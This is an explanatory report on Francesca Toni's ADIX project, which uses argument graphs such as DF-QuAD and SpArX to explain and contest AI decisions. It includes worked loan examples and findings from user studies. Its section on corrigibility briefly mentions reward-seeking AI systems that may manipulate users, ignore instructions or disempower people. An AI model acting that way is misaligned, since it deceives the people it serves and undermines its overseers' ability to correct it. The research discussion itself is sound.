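# Francesca Toni's ADIX project: explaining and contesting AI decisions through computational argumentation

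## The project's aims and the argument graphs it uses

Argumentation-based Deep Interactive eXplanations (ADIX) is a research project in explainable artificial intelligence, the field that tries to show people why an AI system produced a given output. Francesca Toni leads it at Imperial College London with an Advanced Grant from the European Research Council (ERC). The project uses computational argumentation, a branch of AI that represents information as arguments that attack or support one another, and computes which arguments prevail or how strong each one is. Toni proposes to describe how an AI system works as a set of such arguments. A person could then see the reasons for an output, question them, and correct the output if the reasons are bad.

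Toni is Professor in Computational Logic in Imperial's Department of Computing and heads its Computational Logic and Argumentation group. She also founded Imperial's Centre for eXplainable AI, which Francesco Leofante, an assistant professor in the same department, now co-directs. Her personal page, last updated in May 2024, also lists a research chair in argumentation-based explainable AI, named for the Royal Academy of Engineering and J.P. Morgan. Her interest in the subject is much older than the grant. In a staff profile, *Francesca Toni*, she traces her research from abduction, which is reasoning that forms hypotheses to explain something, to argumentation, which she says "makes us unearth and resolve conflicts".

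The ERC funded ADIX through its 2020 call, under grant agreement 101020934. CORDIS, the European Commission's database of the research it funds, lists the project as *Argumentation-based Deep Interactive EXplanations (ADIX)*, with an EU contribution of €2,500,000 and Imperial College London as the only beneficiary. Imperial gives the project's dates as 2021 to 2026, without months. The latest progress report, *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, covers the eighteen months from April 2023 to September 2024. If the first period was equally long, the project began in October 2021, and a five-year grant would have ended in September 2026. No final report appears to be public yet, so the official account does not cover roughly the last two years of the project.

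### What is wrong with a shallow explanation

Toni argued for the project in its statement of objectives on CORDIS, where she wrote that research on explaining AI was mostly producing "shallow, static explanations". A shallow explanation relates an output only to input features, such as the career breaks that counted against a loan applicant, and omits the steps in between. A static explanation is given once, and the person who receives it can neither ask a follow-up question nor change anything by responding.

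*Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024), a position paper from Toni's group, describes a toy loan system with three rules. An applicant who has a job and no career breaks counts as continuously employed, continuously employed applicants get the loan, and everyone else is turned down. An applicant who has a job but once took parental leave would therefore be turned down. A feature-attribution method, which scores each input by its influence on the output, would point to the career break. A deep explanation also shows the internal steps from input to output, so it would reveal the rule that treats parental leave as a gap in employment and give the applicant something much more specific to object to.

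The example is easy because the system already consists of readable rules. A neural network consists of weighted connections, so someone has to build a readable account of it that is still true of the network. According to the progress report on CORDIS, Toni's team therefore wants explanations to match both the system's outputs, which shallow methods also try to do, and its internal structure. Matching the structure is harder, and most of the project's claim to novelty depends on it.

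The first of Toni's three aims was to create "argumentative abstractions" of AI models, which are graphs in which parts of a model appear as arguments that attack or support other parts. Researchers had built such graphs before ADIX. *Argumentative XAI* (Čyras, Rago et al., 2021), a survey that Toni co-wrote, separates complete abstractions from approximate ones. Its example of a complete abstraction is a graph for PageRank, the algorithm that scores webpages by the links between them. Pages and links become arguments, and the graph is equivalent to the web structure that the algorithm works on. For neural networks, the survey found only approximate abstractions, built on an incomplete mapping from the model to the graph. An approximate graph may be far easier to read, but it can also misrepresent the model, and readers cannot tell from the graph alone whether it does.

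Another aim was to use these graphs to generate explanatory exchanges between people and machines. A person who doubts an argument should be able to ask what supports it, or offer a counter-argument, and get an answer. The team has formally defined such exchanges, usually between one person and one machine, though the definitions allow more participants. Toni's remaining aim was to use human feedback to develop "argumentative wrappers", layers around a model that adjust its later outputs without changing the model itself. In September 2024 the team was still working on the wrappers.

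The project's test areas are healthcare and law, where it matters a great deal whether users should trust AI. When Imperial announced the award, Toni told Brogan, in *€2.5m ERC Advanced grant to make AI more accessible*, that transparency would help users trust AI and get more out of it. In healthcare, the team ran a user study with explanations for QCancer, a tool that estimates a patient's risk of cancer, and worked with data from brain-cancer patients and with radiographs showing pneumonia or osteoarthritis. In law, it used contract-law cases and tables of data on reoffending and welfare benefits. Most of this work is testing on datasets, and the case studies meant to show all parts of the theory working together in practice were still in preparation when the reporting period closed.

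### The publication record

The project's publication list on CORDIS has 69 entries dated 2021 to 2024, though at least five works appear twice, once as a conference paper and once as a preprint or technical report. The largest group, in keeping with the project's name, covers argumentative explanations of neural networks, random forests (large collections of decision trees), causal models and probabilistic classifiers, together with theory about the argument graphs themselves, such as how to measure what each argument contributes to a result. Much of the list covers other topics. Half a dozen entries deal with counterfactual explanations, which tell a person what change to the input would have changed the output, and most of those study how to make such advice robust, so that it still holds when the model or the input shifts slightly. Others concern causal discovery, which means working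 out from data which variables influence which. Another group is about programs that learn logical rules from examples, in a formalism where arguments are deductions from assumptions. Others test GPT models on legal reasoning and on detecting negation. Some of this work uses argumentation for purposes other than explaining a model, such as settling conflicts between several models' recommendations.

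The ERC was also not the only funder of the work on this list. Leofante and colleagues thank J.P. Morgan, the Royal Academy of Engineering, an Imperial fellowship scheme and two British doctoral training centres alongside the ERC, and *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (2025) acknowledges the Royal Academy of Engineering and J.P. Morgan as well as ADIX. Shared funding is normal for a group of this size, but it makes the grant's contribution to any one result hard to isolate. The causal strand has since received separate funding. In *Four Imperial scientists win European grants to develop research concepts*, Johns reports a €150,000 ERC grant for CArLA, a planned platform on which users can inspect and dispute the causal models that a program proposes. Toni described it as a way of "delivering impact" from ADIX.

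### Arguments with numbers

The simplest argument graphs contain only attacks. If argument *b* attacks *a*, *c* attacks *b*, and nothing attacks *c*, then *c* is accepted, *b* is rejected and *a* is accepted. The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung set out this scheme in 1995. It is enough for many disputes but suits machine learning less well, because a classifier usually has evidence on both sides, some of it stronger than the rest. Later researchers added a relation of support, and then numbers to represent the strength of arguments.

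The result is the quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, or QBAF, the kind of graph that matters most for ADIX. "Bipolar" refers to the two relations, attack and support. In the definition that Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026), in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, use, a QBAF has four components:

- *A*, a finite set of arguments;
- *R⁻*, a set of ordered pairs of arguments in which the first attacks the second;
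- *R⁺*, a set of ordered pairs in which the first supports the second, with no pair in both *R⁻* and *R⁺*;
- *τ*, a function that gives each argument a base score between 0 and 1.

An argument's base score is its strength before its attackers and supporters are taken into account. Its final strength, written *σ*, is its strength afterwards. A gradual semantics is a fixed rule for calculating final strengths from base scores, attacks and supports. The rule uses only an argument's base score and its place in the graph, not its content, so "semantics", the field's term, has little to do with the meaning of sentences here.

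Researchers have proposed many such rules. The one that recurs in the project's work is DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate", which Antonio Rago, Toni and others published in 2016. It handles one argument at a time, in two steps. First it combines the final strengths of all the argument's attackers, *v₁* to *vₙ*, into a single attacking force *v⁻*:

*v⁻* = 1 − (1 − *v₁*) × (1 − *v₂*) × … × (1 − *vₙ*)

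The same formula, applied to the supporters, gives a single supporting force *v⁺*. Where there are no attackers or no supporters, the force in question is 0. The second step compares the two forces and moves the base score accordingly:

- if *v⁻* = *v⁺*, then *σ* = *τ*;
- if *v⁻* > *v⁺*, then *σ* = *τ* − *τ* × (*v⁻* − *v⁺*);
- if *v⁺* > *v⁻*, then *σ* = *τ* + (1 − *τ*) × (*v⁺* − *v⁻*).

If the attacks on an argument outweigh its support, it loses a share of its base score. If the support outweighs the attacks, it gains a share of the gap between its base score and 1. Its final strength therefore stays between 0 and 1. An argument that nothing attacks or supports keeps its base score. In the tree-shaped graphs that Dejl and colleagues work with, the calculation starts with these outermost arguments and moves inwards to the root, the claim that the whole graph is about.

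Here is an illustration, with invented numbers. A bank's system considers the claim "grant this loan", with a base score of 0.5. One argument supports the claim: the applicant has a steady job, strength 0.70. One attacks it: the applicant has taken career breaks, strength 0.85. With a single argument on each side there is nothing to combine, so *v⁺* is 0.70 and *v⁻* is 0.85. The attack is ahead by 0.15, and the final strength of the claim is

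0.5 − 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.425.

If the bank grants loans only when the claim's strength reaches 0.5, the system refuses this one. The graph shows that it does so because it gave the career breaks slightly more weight than the job.

The claim's base score matters as much as the arguments do. If the bank had started from 0.9, on the view that it should lend unless there is a strong reason against, the same two arguments would have left the claim at 0.765 and the applicant would have received the loan. Starting from 0.5 with a threshold of 0.5 is neutral in that the stronger side always wins. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, use that threshold to label claims true or false, and say they neither validated nor tuned it.

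With several arguments on one side, the combining formula comes into play. Two attackers of strength 0.6 and 0.5 give

1 − (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.5) = 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

Together they are stronger than either alone, but weaker than their sum of 1.1, because each new attacker closes only a share of the remaining gap between the combined force and 1. The arithmetic is the same as for the probability that at least one of two independent events happens. Once one attacker has strength 1, the combined force is already 1 and further attackers add nothing, a weakness that *Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation (Technical Report)* (2018) points out. A single supporter of strength 1 would then cancel the attack exactly, however many other attackers there were.

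Other rules avoid this. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) presents DF-QuAD alongside the quadratic energy semantics, which adds up the supporters' strengths and subtracts the attackers'. It then turns the difference *z* into a push of *z*²/(1 + *z*²), so small differences have very little effect. In the loan example, the difference is −0.15, the push is about 0.022, and the claim ends at 0.489, so the bank still narrowly refuses the loan.

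The two rules can also lead to opposite decisions from the same arguments and scores. In one example, the claim again has a base score of 0.5, and one supporter of strength 0.9 faces the two attackers of 0.6 and 0.5. Under DF-QuAD the support outweighs the attacks by 0.9 to 0.8, the claim rises to 0.55, and the bank lends. Under quadratic energy the attackers' total of 1.1 outweighs the 0.9, the claim drops to about 0.48, and the bank refuses. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) notes that DF-QuAD is deterministic, meaning that the same graph with the same base scores always yields the same final strengths. Decisions are therefore repeatable, and anyone can check the calculation by hand. But whoever picks the semantics is making a judgement about lending, because the choice determines whether one strong reason beats two middling ones.

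## Explaining neural networks: faithfulness, understanding and trust

Toni's team bases its deep explanations of neural networks on a result by Nico Potyka, who regularly co-authors papers with her. In *Interpreting Neural Networks as Quantitative Argumentation Frameworks*, Potyka (2020) showed that a multi-layer perceptron, one of the simplest neural networks, is already a particular kind of argument graph.

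### Neurons as arguments

A multi-layer perceptron consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron passes a number, its activation, to the neurons in the next layer. A receiving neuron multiplies each incoming activation by the weight of the connection, adds up the results, adds its own constant, called the bias, and applies an activation function to the total. Potyka used the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1.

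In the translation, every neuron becomes an argument. A connection with a positive weight becomes a support, and one with a negative weight becomes an attack. Unlike the attacks and supports in the loan example, each keeps its weight. An input neuron's base score is simply the input value, and any other neuron's base score is the logistic function of its bias. The gradual semantics is then

*σ* = *φ*(*φ*⁻¹(*τ*) + *w₁σ₁* + … + *wₙσₙ*),

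where *φ* is the logistic function, *φ*⁻¹ is its inverse, and *σ₁* to *σₙ* are the final strengths of the attackers and supporters, with their weights *w₁* to *wₙ*.

Suppose a neuron has a bias of −1. It receives an activation of 1 through a weight of 2, and an activation of 0.5 through a weight of −1. The network computes −1 + 2 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the logistic function turns this into 0.62. In the graph, the same neuron is an argument with a base score of 0.27, one supporter and one attacker. The inverse of the logistic function turns 0.27 back into −1, the supporter adds 2, the attacker subtracts 0.5, and the final strength is again 0.62.

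The match is exact because Potyka designed the semantics to copy the network's arithmetic. More surprisingly, the semantics also has almost all the properties that argumentation researchers want from such a rule, and more of them than some rules designed specifically for argument graphs. This gives some justification for using the words "attack" and "support". But the arguments themselves have no content. Until someone works out what a hidden neuron (one between the input and output layers) responds to, there is no claim for anyone to dispute.

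Potyka also conceded that the networks "remain difficult to understand due to their size and density". A network with 30 inputs, two hidden layers of 50 neurons and two outputs becomes a graph of 132 arguments and 4,100 attacks and supports.

### Merging neurons

Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni (2023), in *SpArX*, dealt with the size by shrinking the network before translating it. Their method, SpArX, groups the neurons in each hidden layer that behave alike and replaces each group with a single neuron. The paper's small example is a network trained on XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network has four hidden neurons, with these activations:

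| Hidden neuron | Input (0, 0) | Input (0, 1) | Input (1, 0) | Input (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

SpArX calculates the distance between two neurons by taking the difference between their activations on each input, squaring the differences, adding them up and taking the square root. Neurons 1 and 3 are 0.1 apart, and neurons 2 and 4 are 0.8 apart. Every other pair is between 2.3 and 2.9 apart, so a standard clustering algorithm set to produce two clusters puts 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. The first cluster is active when only the second input is on, and the second cluster is active when only the first input is on. Both clusters support the output, so readers can now see from the graph that the rule is one input or the other, but not both.

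SpArX gives the merged neuron the average of its members' biases and incoming weights. It adds up their outgoing weights, because the merged neuron replaces all its members. This produces a global explanation, a single graph meant to describe the network on all inputs. For a local explanation, which concerns one input such as a particular loan application, SpArX generates random neighbours of that input and recalculates the weights to fit the network's behaviour there, with the nearest neighbours counting most. Both explanations use the same clusters, but an argument that matters a lot overall may matter very little for one applicant.

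SpArX also extends Potyka's translation to other activation functions, but as written the translation is not exact for every ReLU network. ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged, so it has no true inverse, and the paper's substitute loses negative biases. For example, a ReLU neuron with a bias of −1 and an incoming total of 2 has an activation of 1, but the translation gives the matching argument a base score of 0 and a final strength of 2. Storing the bias itself would solve the problem. The experiments below are unaffected because they compare the original network with the merged network, before any translation.

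### Two kinds of faithfulness

Merging loses information, and Ayoobi and colleagues measure the loss in two ways. Input-output unfaithfulness is the squared difference between the outputs of the original and merged networks, summed over a dataset. Structural unfaithfulness also counts the squared difference between each hidden neuron's activation and that of the merged neuron that replaces it. Lower is better on both. The local versions give more weight to inputs near the one being explained.

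The XOR network shows how merging neurons can cause structural unfaithfulness without changing the output. If the network uses ReLU, one merged neuron has an activation of 1.75, where the originals had 1.7 and 1.8, and the other has 1.9, where the originals had 2.3 and 1.5. The hidden layer then contributes 0.325 to structural unfaithfulness, nearly all of it from neurons 2 and 4. Yet if the neurons in each pair had equal outgoing weights, the output would not change.

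A network can also produce similar outputs through different internal computations. In *Deep Argumentative Explanations*, an earlier project of Toni's group, Albini, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2020) paired similar inputs for which a network gave nearly the same prediction. Across three networks, the intermediate activations still differed by 19% to 41% on average. An explanation that matches only the outputs would not capture these differences.

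Ayoobi and colleagues tested SpArX on three standard datasets: 150 iris flowers, 569 breast tumours, and 11,000 records from COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend within two years. Each network had two hidden layers of 50 neurons. For global explanations the comparison was with Hessian Aware Pruning (HAP), which compresses a network by removing the parameters it is least sensitive to. For local ones it was with LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model around a single input. With 80% of the hidden neurons merged away, the unfaithfulness scores were:

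| Measure | Methods compared | Iris | Breast cancer | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global, outputs | HAP / SpArX | 0.28 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.21 | 0.26 / 0.00 |
| Global, structure | HAP / SpArX | 3.00 / 0.02 | 116.20 / 2.34 | 1.20 / 0.05 |
| Local, outputs | LIME / SpArX | 0.321 / 0.071 | 0.162 / 0.016 | 0.022 / 0.008 |

SpArX scores better than HAP and LIME in every comparison, but neither of those methods was designed for these tests. HAP is meant to make networks smaller, not to preserve individual activations, and Ayoobi and colleagues say that the result does not make SpArX the better compression method. LIME produces one short list of feature weights, whereas SpArX keeps a fifth of the hidden neurons and so has far more capacity to fit the original network.

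In the test of scale, SpArX's explanations were faithful, but the one for the largest network was too complex for anyone to read. The test used a dataset of 581,012 patches of forest and networks of up to five hidden layers of 500 neurons. LIME's error ranged from 0.24 to 0.37, while SpArX's never exceeded 0.0064. At 80% compression, however, the largest network still has 100 clusters in each of its five hidden layers. The paper measures cognitive complexity, or how hard an explanation is to take in, by multiplying the numbers of clusters in the hidden layers, which here gives ten billion.

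A readable example needs a much smaller network. Ayoobi and colleagues trained one on COMPAS with a single hidden layer of 20 neurons, then merged these into three clusters, which left about 95% of its classifications unchanged. One cluster attacks the prediction that a person will reoffend and two support it. Each can be labelled with a word cloud of the features that influence it most. One of the supporting clusters depends only on a feature called "is_violent_recid". Ayoobi and colleagues count it in the explanation's favour that everyone in the data with that feature did reoffend. But the feature may record reoffending itself, in which case the network had been given part of the answer. An explanation ought to expose this kind of fault, though a shallow chart of feature scores would probably have exposed it too.

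### What merging does to the explanations

Even a merged graph may need further explanation, such as a score for how much each argument or attack contributed to the output. In a 2025 workshop paper from Toni's group, *On the Impact of Sparsification on Quantitative Argumentative Explanations in Neural Networks*, Peacock, Mansi and colleagues checked whether merging preserves these scores. They computed the scores for the original network, averaged them within each cluster, and compared the averages with scores from the merged graph.

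Compression preserved the arguments' scores fairly well. The rank correlation between scores before and after compression was above 0.8 on all four datasets, even with 90% of the hidden neurons merged away. The set of ten highest-scoring arguments was less stable, with between 64% and 73% staying in the top ten at 50% compression. For the iris data this share rose at the highest compression levels, perhaps only because so few arguments were left to fill the ten places.

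Scores for attacks and supports did much worse. Between 23% and 62% of the ten most influential ones kept their place, and for most datasets and compression levels the figure was below 40%. In many cases the single most influential connection dropped out of the top ten. These networks had at most ten neurons per hidden layer, because the scores take so much computation, and Peacock and colleagues suggest that a different way of averaging might preserve more. Still, the result is awkward for ADIX, because a deep explanation is supposed to show how one step leads to the next, and merging preserves the connections between steps least.

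Merging did help with a third kind of explanation, which finds what changes to the weights would produce a desired output. Changes worked out on the small graph seldom produced that output in the full network, but they were a good starting point for the search. For networks with at least 500 connections, starting from the changes found on a graph compressed by 90% cut the average running time by 43% to 87%.

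### Images, and the limit of scale

*ProtoArgNet* (Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni, 2025) applied the method to images. ProtoArgNet is a new classifier, so it has to be trained from scratch and cannot explain a network already in use. It learns typical image patches, such as a bird's beak or tail, and combines them into one pattern for each class. An argument graph then shows which parts of a picture support the classification and which attack it. When the researchers coloured the tail black in a picture of a Baird's sparrow, the graph showed the head as support and the tail as an attack.

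The extra structure did not reduce accuracy. ProtoArgNet identified 85.4% of birds in a standard test, against 83.6% for the best of eight similar methods, and beat them more narrowly on cars and brain scans. On a task the researchers devised, where the answer depends on the relative positions of a circle and a triangle, it scored 99.8% while the others did no better than chance. Its explanations were also smaller, with about 25 active patches per bird picture, against 95 for the next best method. But the argument graph covers only the last part of the system, and the large conventional image network that produces the patches is as opaque as before.

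None of this comes close to the size of a large language model, and SpArX handles only multi-layer perceptrons, which are at most one component of such a model. Other researchers cannot yet fully explain language models either. Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to understand networks completely and towards work more immediately useful for safety.

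### Do explanations make people trust AI?

In 2021 Toni told Brogan that AI's inability to explain its outputs causes "human mistrust", and predicted that transparency "will enable users to better trust AI". SpArX offers no evidence on this, because Ayoobi and colleagues left studies with people to future work.

Albini and colleagues had tested their deep explanations on 72 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants saw how a network sorted news articles by topic, and found the deep explanations easier to understand, more insightful and better at inspiring trust than those of LIME and SHAP, another popular feature-attribution method. The researchers used only articles that the network had classified with over 95% confidence. This was sensible, because a poor prediction can make a good explanation look bad, but it gave participants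 little chance to show whether the explanations would make them wary when the network was unsure.

ADIX's own user study concerned QCancer, the cancer-risk tool. An earlier study had found that a chart of feature weights did not make family doctors trust QCancer more or follow it more often, possibly because they found the chart hard to understand. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) therefore compared explanations in a study of 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. Each participant read about four fictitious patients, with a predicted risk of gastro-oesophageal cancer and an explanation for each.

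The explanations came from two methods, SHAP and Occlusion-1. SHAP scores a feature by averaging its effect over many combinations of the other features. Occlusion-1, the simpler method, sets one feature to a healthy baseline value, keeps the others fixed, and measures how much the predicted risk changes. Everyone saw SHAP as a chart. Half also saw Occlusion-1 as a chart, and the other half saw it as a few lines of text.

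Patients could easily mistake even the simpler method's figures for shares of their total risk. One patient, a 65-year-old heavy smoker with several symptoms, had a predicted risk of 31.9%. According to the Occlusion-1 text, difficulty swallowing had increased the risk by 30.8 percentage points, age by 28.7 and indigestion by 22.1. Those three alone add up to more than 80 points. They can exceed the total because each figure is the effect of changing one feature while the others stay the same, and the risk factors amplify one another.

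Participants rated their understanding of each explanation, and their trust in it, from 0 to 10. With its text and chart formats pooled, Occlusion-1 scored about half a point higher than SHAP on each scale. Much of that lead seems to come from the format. On understanding, the Occlusion-1 text scored higher than the SHAP chart by 0.80 points among the public and 0.67 among the students, whereas the Occlusion-1 chart had no statistically reliable lead over SHAP in either group. Members of the public also rated the text about a point higher than the chart when both gave the same Occlusion-1 figures. The results for trust were less consistent. The public trusted the Occlusion-1 text more than the SHAP chart, but among the students only the Occlusion-1 chart had a reliable lead. Rago and colleagues could not find a fair way to put SHAP into plain words, so the study had no text version of it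 and cannot fully separate the effect of format from that of content.

They also tested understanding by asking participants to pick the correct meaning of the percentages from four descriptions, where a random guess would be right 25% of the time. The public did no better than chance with either method, and neither did the students with SHAP. The students did better with Occlusion-1, but by the paper's estimate they still chose correctly only about 39% of the time. Yet participants' average ratings of their own understanding ranged from about 5.5 to 6.8 out of 10. Rago and colleagues acknowledge that the question may have been too hard, but many people clearly felt they understood percentages whose meaning they could not identify.

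The study provides little evidence about Toni's larger claim. SHAP and Occlusion-1 both give shallow explanations of the kind ADIX set out to improve on. Every participant received an explanation, so the study could not compare them with people who saw only the prediction, and participants rated their trust in the explanation rather than in QCancer. A rating also cannot show whether trust is warranted, which requires it to rise where the system is reliable and fall where it is not. A good explanation of the loan system that penalises parental leave, for example, should make people trust that system less. Testing for warranted trust would mean including bad predictions and observing what people do with them. Rago and colleagues cite a study in which doctors' reported understanding did not correlate with how much the explanations influenced their decisions.

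### Evidence instead of a recommendation

Part of the trouble may be that the explanation comes after the answer. Once a system has recommended something, people tend to accept or dismiss it without much thought. In 2023 Tim Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Queensland, proposed an alternative called "evaluative AI", in which the system presents the evidence for and against each of several options and the person weighs it.

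In August 2026 Miller and Toni co-wrote a position paper with others, *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026), which proposes argument graphs as the basis for evaluative AI. It treats both options and pieces of evidence as arguments, and uses a gradual semantics to rank the options by final strength. In its simplified medical example, symptoms support or attack possible diagnoses, which in turn support or attack treatments. With every base score at 0.5, antivirals and antibiotics tie at 0.40 and a bronchodilator, which opens the airways, gets 0.31. The doctor can trace each figure back to the symptoms and change any score that looks wrong.

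Here the graph computes the ranking itself, so an explanation drawn from it cannot misrepresent a separate network. The hard part is instead building the graph. Yin and colleagues assume that someone has already found the right arguments, connections and scores, and admit that finding them is the main bottleneck in practice. They also list properties that a ranking should have, such as that new evidence for an option should never lower its place. Several existing semantics satisfy the basic properties, but it is unclear whether any keeps the ranking stable when scores change slightly.

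Yin and colleagues say that the ranking is not a final decision, but a busy doctor could easily treat the first item as the recommendation that evaluative AI was meant to avoid. The paper reports no trial with users, so it is unclear whether people would weigh the evidence or look only at the top item.

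## What it takes to contest an AI decision

An explanation is of limited use to a rejected loan applicant who cannot act on it. In their 2024 position paper, Leofante and colleagues argue that people should also be able to contest an AI decision, which means challenging it on stated grounds and having it corrected if the challenge succeeds. They base their case on ethical guidelines and the law, which call for contestability. They argue that a contestable system needs explanations, grounds from the challenger, redress (a way to put things right) and interaction between the two sides, and that computational argumentation can provide all four.

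People have a legal right to contest some AI decisions, but that right does not appear to require the kind of software the group wants to build. The position paper quotes a principle from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that people harmed by an AI system should get plain information about the factors and logic behind its output, so that they can challenge it. From Article 22(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, the paper quotes only the right to contest certain fully automated decisions. A longer extract in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) also includes the rights to human intervention and to express a point of view. Under that wording, a bank could apparently comply by having an employee reconsider an application, without any software that can process a challenge.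 Guidelines cover contestability less consistently than the law does. According to *Responsible AI Question Bank* (2024), a tool for assessing AI risks, most frameworks for responsible AI do not explicitly include contestability, and others cover it only implicitly, under transparency or fairness.

Redress most clearly separates contestability from ordinary explainable AI, which usually does not require anyone to correct the system. In the paper's loan example, the bank might change its rule on career breaks to exempt those taken for training or parental leave. Leofante and colleagues accept that an applicant could contest a refusal without an explanation, though knowing the reason makes for a better challenge.

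The weakest part of the paper's case is its claim that argumentation is "ideally and uniquely suited" to the task. The paper cites separate bodies of research on explaining models, revising argument graphs and conducting dialogues. Much of the research on redress concerns editing argument graphs in general rather than correcting a working AI system. One of the paper's clearest examples of redress, FIND, needs no argument graph. Toni and two colleagues published this tool in 2020. It shows users word clouds for the neurons in a text classifier. Users disable the neurons that respond to the wrong words, and further training adjusts the model to work without them.

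Leofante and colleagues also say that formal verification, which proves mathematically that a system behaves as specified, and logic-based explanation could help, which is hard to reconcile with the word "uniquely". They acknowledge that researchers had solved only individual parts of the problem, and that combining these into an end-to-end system would take considerable engineering. There is some evidence that argument graphs suit people. *A Little of That Human Touch* (2024), an overview by Rago, cites research in which people treated supporting an argument as distinct from attacking its attacker. But it also warns that a graph alone is not a sufficient explanation for a person.

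### Output, reasoning or model

A person can challenge a single output, the reasoning behind it, or the whole model. Leofante and colleagues illustrate all three with loan rules that require continuous employment and treat any career break as a gap. Someone challenging the output might say their employer encouraged them to take the breaks for training. Someone challenging the reasoning might object that the continuous employment rule should not have counted their parental leave as a gap. A regulator could challenge the whole model, without any applicant in mind, by objecting that loans should not depend on continuous employment.

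A list of influential features may be enough to challenge an output, but it can hide what is wrong with the reasoning. Suppose a second bank has no concept of continuous employment but also lends only to people with a job and no career breaks, because it believes that people who take breaks are less likely to repay. The two banks approve and refuse the same applicants, so any method that looks only at inputs and outputs will list the same features for both, with a job counting in an applicant's favour and career breaks counting against. The first bank's problem is a bad definition of continuous employment, which an exception for parental leave would fix. To rebut the second bank's belief, an applicant would need evidence that people who take breaks are no less likely to repay.

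The explanation also has to match how the system works. For example, when SpArX merges neurons, the influence of individual connections often changes, so a person who challenges a step in the merged graph may be objecting to something the network does not do.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) proves that, if the system has the right data about a person, a decision that is contestable in the paper's sense implies that the model is inaccurate somewhere. When the data is wrong, the model may not be at fault. Huang and Grote describe a mortgage applicant, Aisha, whom a bank rejects because its record of her debts or income is wrong or out of date. Although correcting that record is the only challenge that matters to Aisha, Leofante and colleagues set such cases aside as trivial because correcting an input does not require changing the model.

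### Recourse, debugging and corrigibility

Contesting a decision is different from recourse, which is advice on how to get a better result next time. Huang and Grote describe recourse as forward-looking and contestability as backward-looking. Recourse presupposes that the decision was acceptable and that both sides are cooperating, whereas a challenge is adversarial, because the applicant suspects an error that the institution may prefer not to reveal. Advice to take fewer career breaks would not help someone who has already taken parental leave, and it would presuppose that the bank was right to count the leave against them.

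In model debugging, developers usually look for faults and fix them, often during training. Leofante and colleagues place contestation after training, and applicants or regulators may start it. The two can overlap at the end of a contestation, since redress sometimes means retraining the model.

An AI system is corrigible if its human overseers can correct it. Leofante and colleagues regard corrigibility research as narrower than their own because it concentrates on systems that pursue a reward and may have incentives to manipulate users, ignore instructions or disempower people. A few loan rules have no such incentives, but applicants may still have no way to challenge them. Applicants could also be unable to challenge a system that obeys every instruction from the bank.

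### Contesting the loan refusal

The invented loan example illustrates a challenge with numbers. The bank refused the loan because the career breaks (0.85) outweighed the steady job (0.70), leaving the claim below the threshold of 0.5.

Suppose the applicant replies that the breaks were parental leave, and the reply has a strength of 0.6. It attacks the argument about career breaks, not the claim itself, so DF-QuAD first reduces that argument to

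0.85 − 0.85 × 0.6 = 0.34.

The job is now ahead by 0.70 − 0.34 = 0.36, and the claim, which has a base score of 0.5, rises to

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.68.

The bank grants the loan.

The bank could also object that the applicant has sent no proof of the leave. If this objection has a strength of 0.8, it reduces the strength of the reply from 0.6 to 0.12. The claim then has a strength of about 0.48, and the refusal stands. A letter from the employer that attacks the bank's objection with a strength of 0.9 would raise the claim back to 0.66.

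It is also possible to start from the result and work out how strong the original reply needs to be. For the job to outweigh the career breaks, a reply of strength *r* must satisfy

0.85 × (1 − *r*) < 0.70,

which is true for any *r* above about 0.18. Even a fairly weak reply would therefore win the applicant the loan.

### Working backwards from the result

Two papers that Toni co-wrote turn this inverse question into a search problem. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* uses graphs in which each attack or support has a weight between 0 and 1 that multiplies the strength passing along it. The task is to find weights that give a chosen argument the desired final strength. If both weights in the original loan graph start at 1, reducing the attack's weight to about 0.82 raises the claim's final strength to 0.5.

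The paper's algorithm first measures how sensitive the claim's final strength is to a small change in each weight. In the loan graph, this sensitivity is −0.425 for the attack and +0.35 for the support. The algorithm then adjusts every weight slightly to move the claim's strength toward the target, recalculates, and repeats until the strength is within 0.01 of the target. Some targets cannot be reached. The claim's strength has a maximum of 0.85, when the support has full weight and the attack has 0, and a minimum of 0.075, when those weights are reversed. The paper proves that every value between the two extremes is attainable.

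In tests on synthetic graphs, the algorithm always reached its target. It took less than 1.5 seconds on average on random graphs of 10 to 100 arguments, and at most 12.5 seconds on average on denser graphs shaped like neural networks, with up to 904 connections. For the random graphs, the researchers set the target halfway between the minimum and maximum, so a solution always existed. In the paper's own example, however, a user wants a film's score to be 0.3 instead of 0.827, and by the paper's figures no choice of weights could bring it below about 0.78, because the arguments about the film are all very weak.

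A more serious limitation is that a result can be attainable without being justified. Setting every weight to 0 always returns the claim to its base score, which in the loan example is enough for approval. The applicant can therefore be approved if the bank ignores every argument, including the one about the job. In a film recommender, the user's taste may be reason enough to change the weights, but a bank needs some other reason, which the algorithm does not provide.

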